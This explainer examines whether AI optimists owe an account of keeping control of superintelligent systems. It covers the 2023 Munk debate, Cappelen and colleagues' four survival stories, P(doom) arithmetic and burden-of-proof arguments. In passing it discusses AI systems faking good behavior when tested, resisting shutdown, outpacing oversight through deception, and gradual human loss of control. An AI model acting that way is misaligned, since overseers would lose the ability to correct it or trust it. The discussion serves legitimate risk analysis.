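# Asking AI optimists how humans would stay in control of systems smarter than themselves

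## What is being asked, and of whom

In arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence, each side often asks the other for a mechanism. A skeptic asks how a computer program could possibly cause a catastrophe. The risk proponent, someone who argues that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, replies by asking how people would control a program that outthinks them. Both questions are mechanism demands, which are requests to explain step by step how a predicted outcome would come about. Risk proponents direct theirs at optimists, meaning anyone who thinks, for whatever reason, that people will probably come through the arrival of very capable AI safely.

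Skepticism that superintelligent AI would exterminate humanity is easy to find. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, shares the worry about self-improving AI but complains that the discussion jumps from "more intelligent than us" to extermination as though the steps between were obvious. A machine that clever could instead negotiate, deter people from interfering, or leave for the asteroids. The complaint is fair, but Kornetzke's alternatives also include manipulating people and becoming impossible to control. A reader could accept all of them, stop worrying about extermination, and still not know how humans would stay in control.

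Both halves appear in the scholarly literature. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the difficulty of building a machine that lets people switch it off strengthens the case for existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) tries to meet the skeptics' demand by working through pathways to extinction and answering objections such as that AI has no body. On the reversed demand, Kate Vredenburgh notes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that people debating AI risk usually assume survival and ask what could end it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then look for ways this could be avoided and find four.

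### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess engine beats every grandmaster and does not qualify, because chess is all it does. A system that outdid the best people at chemistry, litigation, fraud and military planning would. The distance by which a system exceeds its overseer is the capability gap, and it can open quickly. In Go, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues recount in *The Problem* (2025), programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. (Go is a closed game that a computer can play against itself millions of times, so the speed there sets no timetable for fraud or chemistry.)

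Alignment means giving an AI system aims that do not lead it to act against people. If a firm tells an aligned system to raise profits, the system will not falsify the accounts, even when nobody is checking. Some definitions require more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines alignment as the challenge of ensuring that systems reliably pursue human values and interests. A system that merely left people alone would not be aligned in this sense.

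Oversight means checking what an AI system does and stopping it when it misbehaves, whatever its aims. For example, a second program might read each command a coding agent tries to run and block any that would erase the logs. This check has to work even if erasing the logs would serve the agent's aims. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for methods that let a weaker overseer, usually with help from AI, reliably supervise a stronger system.

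Human control, which is broader than either, is people's continuing ability to detect, correct, restrict or switch off AI systems and to decide how to use them. People can lose this ability while they still have an off switch. A hospital controls its triage software if it can turn the software off tonight and have nurses do the job tomorrow. Once the nurses who knew how have retired, the hospital can still turn the software off, but it has nobody to take over the job. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, described a society-wide version in a 2023 interview with the Canadian outlet The Hub. In his scenario, firms with AI chief executives outcompete firms without them, the same happens with armies and governments, and people lose control even though no machine has disobeyed an order.

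Burden of proof concerns who must support a claim and what to assume if nobody does. A drug maker can't sell a pill until it persuades the regulator that the pill is safe. The default is the opposite in a criminal trial, where the accused goes free unless the prosecution proves guilt. Tegmark proposed the drug rule as the model for AI.

### Precedent, path, assurance

Someone who asks "How would you control it?" may want any of three things, and an answer that provides one may not address the others.

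Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has asked for a precedent, meaning a case in which a less capable party controlled a more capable one. To be of much use, the precedent has to resemble human control of smarter AI in the size of the capability gap and in how long the control lasted. A company board may well manage a cleverer chief executive, but it can call on courts, auditors and plenty of people as clever as the executive. A good precedent would show that such control is possible, but it would not show engineers what to build. The lack of one would not prove that control is impossible, just as the lack of a moon landing before 1969 did not prove that landing there was impossible.

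A path is a sequence of steps from present systems to lasting control, and one can test each step separately. If a step relies on a training method, for example, the questions are whether the method gives a system the aim its designers intended, whether they could tell if it hadn't, and whether it still works on a system far more capable than the one they tried it on. Because control has to last, a plan that ends when the first superintelligence starts running is only part of a path.

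An assurance is a statement of how small the chance of failure is, with reasons to believe it. Aircraft makers give one when they quote a failure rate and show the tests that support it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a numerical standard of this kind for AI.

Optimists commonly have part of a plan for keeping control but no assurance that it will work. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, told The Hub in 2023 that he had thought a great deal about designing AI for safety and had a potential solution, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." He then said he wasn't worried because he had a solution. The solution may be good, but his lack of worry depends on knowing that it works, and he had just said that we don't.

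### Who owes which answer

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* is a forum post that attempts a list of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI. Its dozens of entries range from the claim that brains rely on quantum effects no computer can copy to the claim that a superintelligence would simply leave Earth. Its top-level groups include "Fizzlers", who think superintelligence isn't happening, and "Anthropociders", who would welcome an AI takeover. The Anthropociders don't expect humans to survive, so it isn't useful to call them optimists. Most of the rest fall into three camps. AI companies need separate treatment because they build these systems as well as holding views about them.

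People who doubt that superintelligence is coming don't have to explain how to control it, but they do need a reason for the doubt that is strong enough to justify making no plans. Steven Byrnes, who thinks the risk is serious, argues in *Munk AI debate* (2023) that nobody should be 99 percent sure that a given kind of AI is more than thirty years away, and that people who plan cities or pensions normally look that far ahead anyway. In a 2022 poll of 97 AI researchers cited in the *Taxonomy*, 22 percent said that AI with general human-level ability would never arrive, and another 34 percent said it was more than fifty years away. Four years of rapid progress have made both answers harder to defend.

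Optimists who expect alignment to work don't need a precedent for a weaker party controlling a stronger one, because they expect the stronger party to have no aims that set it against the weaker one. They do need to explain how we would get to that outcome, and what the explanation must include depends on why they expect success. Those who think capable AI will be benign by default, perhaps because intelligence brings good values or because a system will care what its builders meant, need to explain why that default holds. Those who think alignment is a real problem that researchers will solve in time need to describe the method and some way of telling whether it has worked on a system that can fake good behavior.

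Optimists who trust oversight or institutions have the most to justify. They accept that a system may have bad aims, but expect off-switches, isolated computers, rival AIs, or ordinary law and commerce to contain it anyway. They are claiming that the less capable will contain the more capable, so it is fair to ask them for a precedent, the steps by which containment would work, and the odds that it would succeed.

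It is hard to say how many people hold each view. Among respondents to a British poll who put the risk from AI below 1 percent, 34 percent thought that AI could not defeat humanity and 35 percent thought that it would not want to. The most popular reason, at 61 percent (respondents could evidently give several), was that something else would destroy civilization first, which does not explain how humans would stay in control of AI.

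A professor who says that things will probably be fine is making a forecast, but a company that says so while building the system owes people assurance, because it is asking everyone else to live with the result. By early November 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had posted that humans must never cede control to superintelligence. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, calls this incoherent because it presumes people can build superintelligence and keep control of it. That seems too quick, since building a thing and controlling it do not contradict each other on their face. O'Shei's evidence is that developers who refuse AI tools lose their jobs, which bears on who sets the terms of work but hardly at all on whether anyone could correct or stop a superintelligent machine. Still, the statement O'Shei reports from Altman gives only an aim,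 with no plan for achieving it and no assurance that it will be achieved. Tegmark would write the assurance into law. In a later podcast debate, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he argued for banning the development of superintelligence unless it can go ahead safely and controllably, with strong public support.

### The Munk Debate of 2023

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a sold-out debate at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio for the motion and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against it. Bengio, of the Mila institute in Montreal, shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton. Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, studies AI and complex systems.

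Tegmark did make the reversed demand there more than once. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, he used his rebuttal to ask the other side for evidence that AI was not a threat, the probability of superhuman AI, and a plan to keep its goals in line with human ones. Later he named three dangers (misuse, misaligned goals, and machines outcompeting people) and asked LeCun and Mitchell what they would do about each. Someone on stage also wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, as drug makers do. Tegmark was mainly asking for a plan, and to a lesser extent for the odds.

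LeCun proposed building a system about as clever as a mouse, making sure it behaves, and only then building a cleverer one. He said turbojets became safe through the same kind of long, hard engineering work. This is at least the outline of a plan, and it would be a good one if lessons from the weaker system carried over to the stronger one. The turbojet comparison doesn't show that they would, because a turbojet can't know it is being tested and an AI system might. On misuse, LeCun replied that good people are more numerous and would have more powerful AI. He had also told The Hub that if nobody could make the technology safe, "we're just not going to build it", and gave the abandoned plans for nuclear-powered cars and rockets as examples.

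Mitchell rejected the premise. She saw no evidence that superintelligence was coming, and she thought it a fallacy to imagine a machine that was smarter than people in every respect but lacked the common sense to understand their requests. Byrnes replied that "common sense" covers two things, knowing how the world works and being moved by right and wrong, and that high-functioning sociopaths have the first without the second. Mitchell also argued that the many layers of modern society protect it against sudden shocks, but she was mainly discussing the risk of people misusing AI.

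These answers come from two different camps and can't be combined into one position. Byrnes reports that LeCun thought human-level AI might be five to twenty years away, possibly through his own research program, while Mitchell expected that program to fail. Byrnes also compares LeCun's position to a fire chief's. An outside observer can say that fires seldom spread through cities, but the fire chief has to treat the danger as extremely serious, because the chief's work is what keeps fires from spreading. Bengio made a similar point on stage. The forum post *Munk Debate on AI* quotes him as saying that LeCun's safety proposals implied "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed."

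Tim Scarfe and David Foster made the skeptic's demand when they discussed the debate on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), objecting that Tegmark had given no "credible mechanism" for extinction. They agreed with Mitchell, but they also faulted LeCun for offering too few specifics on why nobody should fear superintelligence.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organizers had to collect the final vote by email. The result was 64 to 36, according to a reader's comment under Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) credits the opponents with a win based on that three-point swing. Munk Debates said in a separate notice (2023) that only 3 percent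 of the audience had changed their opinions, which doesn't follow, since people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. The number of email ballots is unknown, and a shift this small could easily be noise. The audience was also voting on whether a threat exists, and someone could be sure that it does and still think LeCun's plan is the best available.

LeCun was confident in 2023 partly because he expected language models like ChatGPT, which he called "intrinsically unsafe", to disappear within five years. That period ends in 2028, but in September 2026 Kelsey Piper reported in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic were using ChatGPT and Claude to help build their successors and meant to hand most AI research over to such systems. OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People would then be reading AI-written reports on the work of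 other AI systems because, Piper says, humans don't have enough attention to monitor them all.

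## The case that optimists owe an account of survival

LeCun, Mitchell and the AI companies have different reasons for thinking that people will be all right, and evidence against one may not count against the others. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and fellow philosophers sort such reasons into four kinds and raise a separate problem for each. They want anyone who thinks the risk is small to say which kind they rely on and how they would deal with its problem.

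### Two premises and four stories

The sorting starts from an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and the second is that if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who doubts that AI will destroy humanity has to doubt at least one of these. Cappelen and colleagues have doubts themselves, and defend only a significant chance of destruction, say 5 percent or more. They use the argument to identify ways a premise could be false. Each gives a survival story, a specific way in which humanity avoids destruction by AI.

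"Extremely powerful" here means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival, and survival has to last for a few thousand years. Extinction counts as failure, as does a drastic and lasting fall in population or a loss of autonomy so deep that people no longer make meaningful choices. But a world in which AI systems hold political power and leave people fairly free in their private lives counts as survival. An optimist could therefore give a full account of survival without explaining how people would stay in control.

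In a technical plateau, AI never becomes that powerful because the science is too hard. Perhaps intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities rather than a single scale on which a machine could far surpass us, or perhaps larger language models will never learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues reply that more computing power has brought predictable improvements, and that once machines can do AI research, each improvement speeds up the next. (OpenAI and Anthropic now use their models for AI research.) They also doubt that disaster requires superintelligence. Millions of systems about as clever as people might be enough if they ran much of the economy and controlled many of the weapons.

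In a cultural plateau, humanity could build such systems but bans the research. It would have to decide whether to ban only human-level AI, where the boundary is fuzzy, all machine learning, or even programming languages. Governments might enforce the ban by treaty, as with chemical weapons, or by tracking the scarce chips that large models need. The main obstacle is that AI development is a race. Whoever goes ahead collects the rewards and bears only part of the risk, and rivals can continue even if one developer stops.

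A serious accident might persuade everyone at once. The Hindenburg fire ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. To bring about a ban, an accident would have to frighten governments without destroying them, and it would have to be hard to blame on human error or on a fault that engineers could fix. The commentators Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that unrest over lost jobs might lead to a ban instead. In their published replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that such unrest has usually delayed machines without stopping them, as the Luddites found, and that angry workers in the United States have little influence on policy in China. They did find one lasting ban in New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline.

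In an alignment story, extremely powerful AI systems exist, but destroying us would not serve any of their goals. Even a machine interested only in obscure mathematics might qualify. Cappelen and colleagues still expect conflict, because computation takes energy and materials that people also want. People also intend to keep control of their machines, which gives a machine with almost any goal a reason to resist. Companies will also want AI workers that help them beat other companies. A machine that left for space would be useless to its makers, who would then build one that stayed. Svarc (2025) objects in *Defending Alignment* that none of this shows the conflict would be destructive.

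In an oversight story, AI systems are powerful and have aims that would lead them to destroy us, but we survive because we can reliably detect and disable them. The tools might include lie detectors that compare a model's statements with what it internally represents as true, and a shutdown button that works even when being shut down conflicts with the model's aims.

### Why oversight would not last

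Oversight receives the most detailed criticism. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) had already made most of it in *AI Safety*, while defending the stranger claim that safety measures can do harm. In their analogy, chalk harms a climber who is bound to fall if it lets her get higher first.

The criticism begins with the claim that every safety measure has a bottleneck that can fail, such as the official who must approve the use of a weapon, the switch that cuts the power, or the programmer who wrote the monitoring code. People can make these bottlenecks more reliable, but only up to a realistic limit.

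That limit matters because oversight has to be nearly perfect. Causing damage takes no precision, but safety requires that certain things never happen anywhere for as long as dangerous systems exist. The 2024 paper uses darts to illustrate the difficulty of precision. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the central tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again.

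Small risks also add up. Suppose the chance of a fatal failure of oversight is 0.1 percent in any one year. The chance of getting through 1,000 years is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of disaster is about 63 percent. Over 3,000 years, the chance of disaster is about 95 percent. To keep the total risk under 10 percent for 1,000 years, people would have to hold the yearly risk to roughly 0.01 percent.

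This calculation treats each year's risk as independent of the last. The result would be different if there were a 10 percent chance that the method of oversight had a flaw, with a yearly risk of 1 percent if it did and none if it didn't. The risk in the first year would still be 0.1 percent, but the total would never go above 10 percent, because a sound method would stay sound. Cappelen and colleagues do say that small risks accumulate only if they are not perfectly correlated. They expect a fair amount of independence because there would be many systems, working in different places under different kinds of oversight. That is plausible for broken switches and careless operators, but less so for a flaw in a method that everybody uses, since it would be present everywhere or nowhere.

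The yearly risk might also fall. If it began at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the total risk would level off at about 18 percent. An optimist could hope for something like this, since smarter AI should be able to help invent better safeguards. The reply is that every so often a system would gain a new ability before anyone had a safeguard against it, and over a long enough time these periods would be enough to destroy us. The 2024 paper compares this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Even if Superman is ahead on most days, a single day behind is a disaster, and the later that day comes, the worse the disaster is.

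Bad stretches would probably occur, but the reply doesn't establish how many there would be or how dangerous each would be, and the total risk depends on both. If safety's lead widened quickly enough, later dips in it would hardly matter. Researchers can measure some of this by testing how often a weaker overseer catches a stronger system.

The last step is that even if we had powerful AI and perfectly reliable oversight of it, researchers would go on to build something more powerful, because the existing systems were safe and there was money to be made. They might also find that giving up a little control made their systems much more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues think that developers have already done this many times, building more powerful systems when the ones they had were very unlikely to do serious harm. This step is the most convincing because it needs no estimate of failure rates,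 only the assumption that companies will keep behaving as they do. Governments could order a halt once systems were powerful enough to be useful and still weak enough to oversee, but this would need the same worldwide agreement as an outright ban and would face the same race to build more powerful systems.

### Decades instead of millennia

The argument depends heavily on its time frame of a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues set aside the objections about planning and the shortage of training data partly because they think these matter more over decades than over millennia. They find the precedents for a ban unimpressive partly because none has shaped a technology for a thousand years. In their replies, they grant that nation-states, as well as AI, pose serious risks of an extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years.

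The case changes if the period is thirty years. A technical obstacle or a ban would have to hold only that long, and public alarm can slow a technology for decades, as it did with nuclear power. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent adds up to about 3 percent over thirty years. To keep the total under 10 percent, people could tolerate a yearly risk of about 0.35 percent, more than thirty times what the thousand-year calculation allows. That is still a demanding standard for a technology that could kill everyone, but it is far from requiring perfection.

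Part of the argument doesn't depend on how much time passes. If the danger comes from new abilities, it accumulates with each generation of systems. At a 1 percent risk per generation, thirty generations carry a total risk of about 26 percent, whether they take three hundred years or ten. Developers are already racing each other, and there is no natural point at which they would stop. So an optimist who looks only a few decades ahead still has to explain how people would check each new generation before relying on it, as fast as new generations arrive, but doesn't have to show that oversight could stay near-perfect forever.

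### From stories to a number

Cappelen and colleagues turn the four stories into an estimate of what people in the field call P(doom), here the probability that AI destroys humanity. They picture the stories as layers in a Swiss cheese model, a standard image in accident prevention. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when something passes through a hole in every slice. Destruction therefore requires all four stories to fail, and its probability is a product:

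P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails)
× P(cultural plateau fails, given that the technical plateau has failed)
× P(alignment fails, given that both plateaus have failed)
× P(oversight fails, given that both plateaus and alignment have failed)

The relevant probability is that oversight works in a world that already contains extremely powerful systems with dangerous aims, which may well be lower than the probability that it works in general. The paper compares the procedure to tossing up to four weighted coins in turn. Humanity is safe as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed if all four land tails.

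The table below shows the five sets of numbers the paper works through. Each percentage under a story is that story's chance of success if the stories to its left have failed.

| Profile | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
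| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. Someone who gives alignment an even chance, and oversight a 40 percent chance if alignment fails, still has a P(doom) of more than one in five. Multiplication also magnifies disagreement. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance of success that the pessimist does, but the pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the optimist's. Even a single person who puts each story's chance of success between 5 and 25 percent can only narrow P(doom) to between about 32 and 81 percent.

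These numbers show what a person is committed to believing, though they aren't measurements. The demand on optimists gets its force from those commitments. If you are fairly hopeful about the plateaus and give them a combined 80 percent chance, that leaves a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful systems arrive. To keep P(doom) under 5 percent, you must then believe that alignment or oversight would save us more than 75 percent of the time, despite the arguments against them. Cappelen and colleagues think that such confidence needs a defense, and that the strong optimist's row is not a reasonable reading of the evidence.

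If each of four survival stories had more than a 32 percent chance of failing, the product of those chances would be more than 1 percent. So anyone who puts P(doom) below 1 percent must give at least one of the four a 68 percent chance or better, and it is fair to ask which one and why. A general feeling that something will turn up doesn't answer that question, though a specific fifth story could.

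### Stories missing from the list

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that there may well be a fifth survival story. The formula counts every future outside the four stories as one in which humanity is destroyed, so if people could survive in some other way, the result is too high. Dung's example is a world in which many superhuman systems with bad aims keep one another in check. One could broaden the definition of oversight to cover this, but the 40 percent chance given to oversight would still leave out this possibility if nobody was thinking of rival machines when they estimated it.

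Adding a story called "anything else" doesn't solve the problem either, since nobody can judge how likely a set of possibilities is without some idea of what they are. Dung concludes that the method gives an upper bound on P(doom) and suggests pairing it with a lower bound, found by describing particular ways AI could destroy humanity and adding up their probabilities, adjusted for overlap. The total will be too low if any are missed. Meeting the skeptic's demand for a route to catastrophe then helps set the lower bound, and meeting the risk proponent's demand for a route to safety helps set the upper one. If the lower bound comes out above the upper, somebody has made a mistake.

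Cappelen and colleagues accept the rival machines as a fifth story and agree that their figure is an upper bound, but they don't think it is far too high. If you invite a friend to a party and want to know whether he will come, you can list the obvious reasons he might not (illness, a better party, a babysitter who cancels) and estimate how likely each one is. You may have overlooked something, but if he stays away, the reason is very probably on your list.

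The analogy is less reassuring than they suggest. We know why people miss parties because we have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilization live through the arrival of superintelligence. Commenters also found a story missing from their list in the first round of published comments. These are reasons to be less sure that no likely stories remain to be found, though they don't show that any do.

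The claim that an optimist must be confident about some particular story depends on the list of stories being short. Grossi (2025) works out some examples in *What are the odds?*, starting from even odds on each of the four stories, which gives a P(doom) of 6.25 percent. Adding "anything else" at even odds halves the figure to about 3.1 percent. If "anything else" contains four separate stories, each with an even chance, the figure drops to 0.39 percent. With eight stories, a 44 percent chance for each is enough to bring P(doom) below 1 percent, so an optimist can reach that figure without being confident in any of them.

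Relabeling alone can have the same effect. If we split alignment into machines that like us and machines that ignore us, and give each an even chance, P(doom) falls from 6.25 to 3.1 percent although nothing in the world has changed. Even odds mean that we don't know, and the result depends on how many categories we use. The multiplication is sound, but its inputs have to come from evidence about each story. The paper gives reasons for pessimism about each one but no way to convert them into percentages.

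Splitting can also raise the figure. Grossi points out that the best tools for overseeing AI will probably be AI systems, which may be untrustworthy too if alignment has failed. If half of the ways oversight might work depend on aligned AI, its chance of success drops from 50 to 25 percent and P(doom) rises to 9.4 percent. P(doom) rises to 10.4 percent if a ban, which has also failed by that stage, is counted as a crude kind of oversight. A careful person would already have allowed for this, because the formula uses oversight's chance of success after everything else has failed. But the allowance is easy to forget, and forgetting it could make the estimate of P(doom) too low.

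Other layers can fail together for similar reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10 percent. In the four-story calculation, if oversight were certain to fail whenever alignment did, and each of the other three stories had a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail would be 12.5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to their stories as structurally independent, but they also admit that a machine in conflict with people is harder to align and to oversee. Dung and Mai find a similar problem within alignment. In what they call an exploratory analysis, they compared seven techniques against seven general weaknesses, and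 the three techniques that are cheapest to use shared almost all of their weaknesses.

An attempt at one story can even make the next less likely. Grossi imagines a ban that dries up research funding and then fails. A powerful system gets built anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the people who have to oversee it are years out of date. The ban, which was meant to make oversight unnecessary, would have made it harder. The formula can represent this because its term for oversight assumes that a ban has already failed, but anyone who estimates each story's chances separately will probably miss it.

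### Dangers that build up slowly

Vredenburgh objects that the layers suit decisive catastrophes better than accumulative ones. In what she calls a decisive catastrophe, somebody or something with central control causes a disaster all at once, as in a nuclear war. An accumulative catastrophe resembles a financial crisis. For decades banks held less and less cash, and because a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, no failures prompted stricter rules. The system looked sound until a shock came that it could no longer absorb. AI might weaken politics, the economy and the armed forces in the same way, through many connected systems, none of them especially powerful.

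If the danger comes that way, a technical plateau doesn't end it, because people could keep building existing AI into everything. An accident is also less likely to lead to a ban, since small shocks do no visible harm until the system is already fragile. Vredenburgh would look instead to something like the stress tests central banks now run to find out how much strain banks can take.

Vredenburgh doubts that governments would act from caution alone. The precautionary principle, which roughly rules out policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm, might well require a halt if applied to the whole series of AI systems. It doesn't if applied only to the next system, because one more system brings large benefits and adds very little risk. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a real problem in politics. In principle, they say, each year's decision should also take into account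 that it makes reversing course harder in later years, and at some point the growing risk must cross whatever limit the principle sets. But Vredenburgh had already observed that the limit is vague and that no single step ever seems to cross it, so a government that accepted their reply would have a reason to stop eventually but no way to tell when.

On the layers themselves, Cappelen and colleagues answer that a time frame of thousands of years covers slow dangers as well as sudden ones. If fairly weak systems wiped us out over several centuries, those systems were powerful enough to do it, so there was never a technical plateau in their sense. This keeps the formula intact but makes a technical plateau much less plausible. One now has to argue not only that AI will stall somewhere near its present level, but also that AI at that level would be safe to live with for thousands of years, which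 depends on institutions as much as on machines. Anyone who took the plateau to mean only that progress stops will have given it too high a probability, so their P(doom) will be too low. Dung's upper bound holds only for people who have used the stricter definition.

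## Whether claims of danger and claims of safety owe the same account

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask optimists to choose a survival story and defend it. Svarc replied by asking them for their own story of how a conflict between people and machines would lead to the end of humanity. Whether that reply is fair depends on which claims each side has to support, and people who argue about AI disagree about that.

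### Three views of the burden

The blogger Scott Alexander takes the view that both sides are making claims about the future and owe equal support for them. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny therefore has to justify that belief as much as someone who thinks it is large.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, held a claim of danger to the form that engineers use for claims of safety. They took the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and applied a method that ties each claim to an argument and its evidence. They found that the method still worked but that the evidence was of a different kind. For a familiar machine, it can consist of measurements. For a superintelligence that nobody has built, it has to be mostly theory, and somebody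 must then show that the theory is tied to facts. The same would go for a claim that superintelligence will be safe. (The exercise was a trial of the method and gives no verdict on the book.)

Others think that people who claim a system is safe owe a fuller account than those who claim it is dangerous. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the burden of proof "sharply asymmetric and precautionary". A developer can show by example that a system is able to do something, but no finite set of tests can show that it will never do something, because the range of possible inputs is practically endless. Engineers often find a machine's limits by testing it until it breaks, but that is unacceptable if the failure could end civilization. Passing a test is also weaker evidence if the system may have recognized that it was being tested. Navaie looked at ten alignment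 papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is very small, but it suggests that safety research is some way from meeting Navaie's standard.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) reaches a similar position by an evolutionary argument. If general intelligence may not pay off for a species in the long run, people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, should have to show that the risks are manageable, rather than critics having to show that they aren't. The paper says this only allocates the burden of proof and doesn't prohibit anything, but in practice it might amount to a prohibition. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would stop a project at any checkpoint where its developers can't make a case for safety, even if only because the science is too immature. It concedes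 that nobody can yet make a full case for models significantly more advanced than those of its day.

This view is more about whether AI's builders should be allowed to go ahead than about how likely harm is. Being wrong about a harm is worse when the harm is irreversible, even though irreversibility doesn't make it likelier. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the delay needed to rule it out, the delay is justified whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 percent, and a 1 percent chance is ten times that. Someone could think AI will very probably turn out fine and still hold that its builders haven't earned the right to go ahead.

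On the opposite view, the risk proponent has more to explain, because people have survived every technology they have invented so far and the proponent says the next one will be different. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on the podcast EconTalk that the worriers "need to make a more convincing case", as his blog post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) puts it. He wanted a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. Epidemics and climate change have models that anyone can inspect and test against data, but Cowen had asked around and found none for AI after some twenty years of serious discussion. A forum thread, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, records his request: "Show us your models." In a passage that appears in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the economist Robin Hanson similarly complains that his critics call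 it arbitrary to estimate rates from historical trends, but offer no other basis for estimating them and appeal only to uncertainty.

One person in the forum thread did build a model, in which alignment improves at first and then falls rapidly once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's capacity for oversight. The modeler sent it to Cowen and reported that they both thought it was cool but not evidence. That seems right, because a model of something nobody has observed shows what follows from its assumptions but not whether they are true. People who modeled COVID could check their models against case counts. It is hard to see what model of AI catastrophe could pass Cowen's test before the event, and nobody has a tested model of safe superintelligence either.

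Humanity's record of surviving new technologies is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because every living species has survived everything so far, including any that are about to die out. The record is still some evidence, since a technology prone to ending civilization would probably have caused some near-disasters first. But it covers only tools that didn't make plans, so it is weaker evidence about AI systems that could.

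People who warn of danger already give slightly longer arguments. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. Pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones had 5.47. An extra premise may add evidence or may be another thing that has to be true for the conclusion to hold, so the difference doesn't clearly count in the pessimists' favor.

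More usefully, they found that when guests disagreed about existential risk, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements were about causes or forecasts, and only 19 percent were about current facts. So more facts about present systems won't settle much unless somebody also explains how those facts lead to catastrophe or to safety.

### Predicting safety and not being persuaded of danger

Cowen has said that he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world", a remark that a Stanford literary blog used as the headline for *Tyler Cowen*. This describes his reaction to the arguments, and someone could say the same while thinking that the chance of disaster is 1 percent, 40 percent, or impossible to estimate.

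Other statements mix this attitude with a prediction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values. In calling the claim speculative, she criticizes other people's evidence, but "very unlikely" is a forecast of her own. Her remark about values begins to explain that forecast, so it is fair to ask her how a machine would come to care about them. Swoboda and colleagues note that skeptics have made their case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and posts, with hardly any rigorous scholarly treatment. This may be one reason it is often hard to tell whether a skeptic is criticizing the evidence or making a forecast.

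Anyone who predicts that AI will be safe needs to explain how humans would stay in control of it. That requirement doesn't apply to someone who only finds the case for danger unconvincing, although that person should be able to say which step of the case fails. But few people stay merely unconvinced for long. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent is predicting a 98 percent chance of avoiding it.

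Someone who recommends building superintelligence because they are unpersuaded that it is dangerous needs a further reason, since the recommendation makes sense only if it is likely enough to be safe. Similarly, a juror can acquit a man of embezzlement without believing he is innocent, but she needs a better reason than the verdict to hire him to keep her company's books.

Even someone who does predict safety may be able to defend the prediction without explaining a mechanism. Doctors gave people aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. They were right to expect it to work because it had worked for many patients. A good enough record can stand in for an explanation if it is a record of the thing being predicted.

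### Cowen's uncertainty and Alexander's reply

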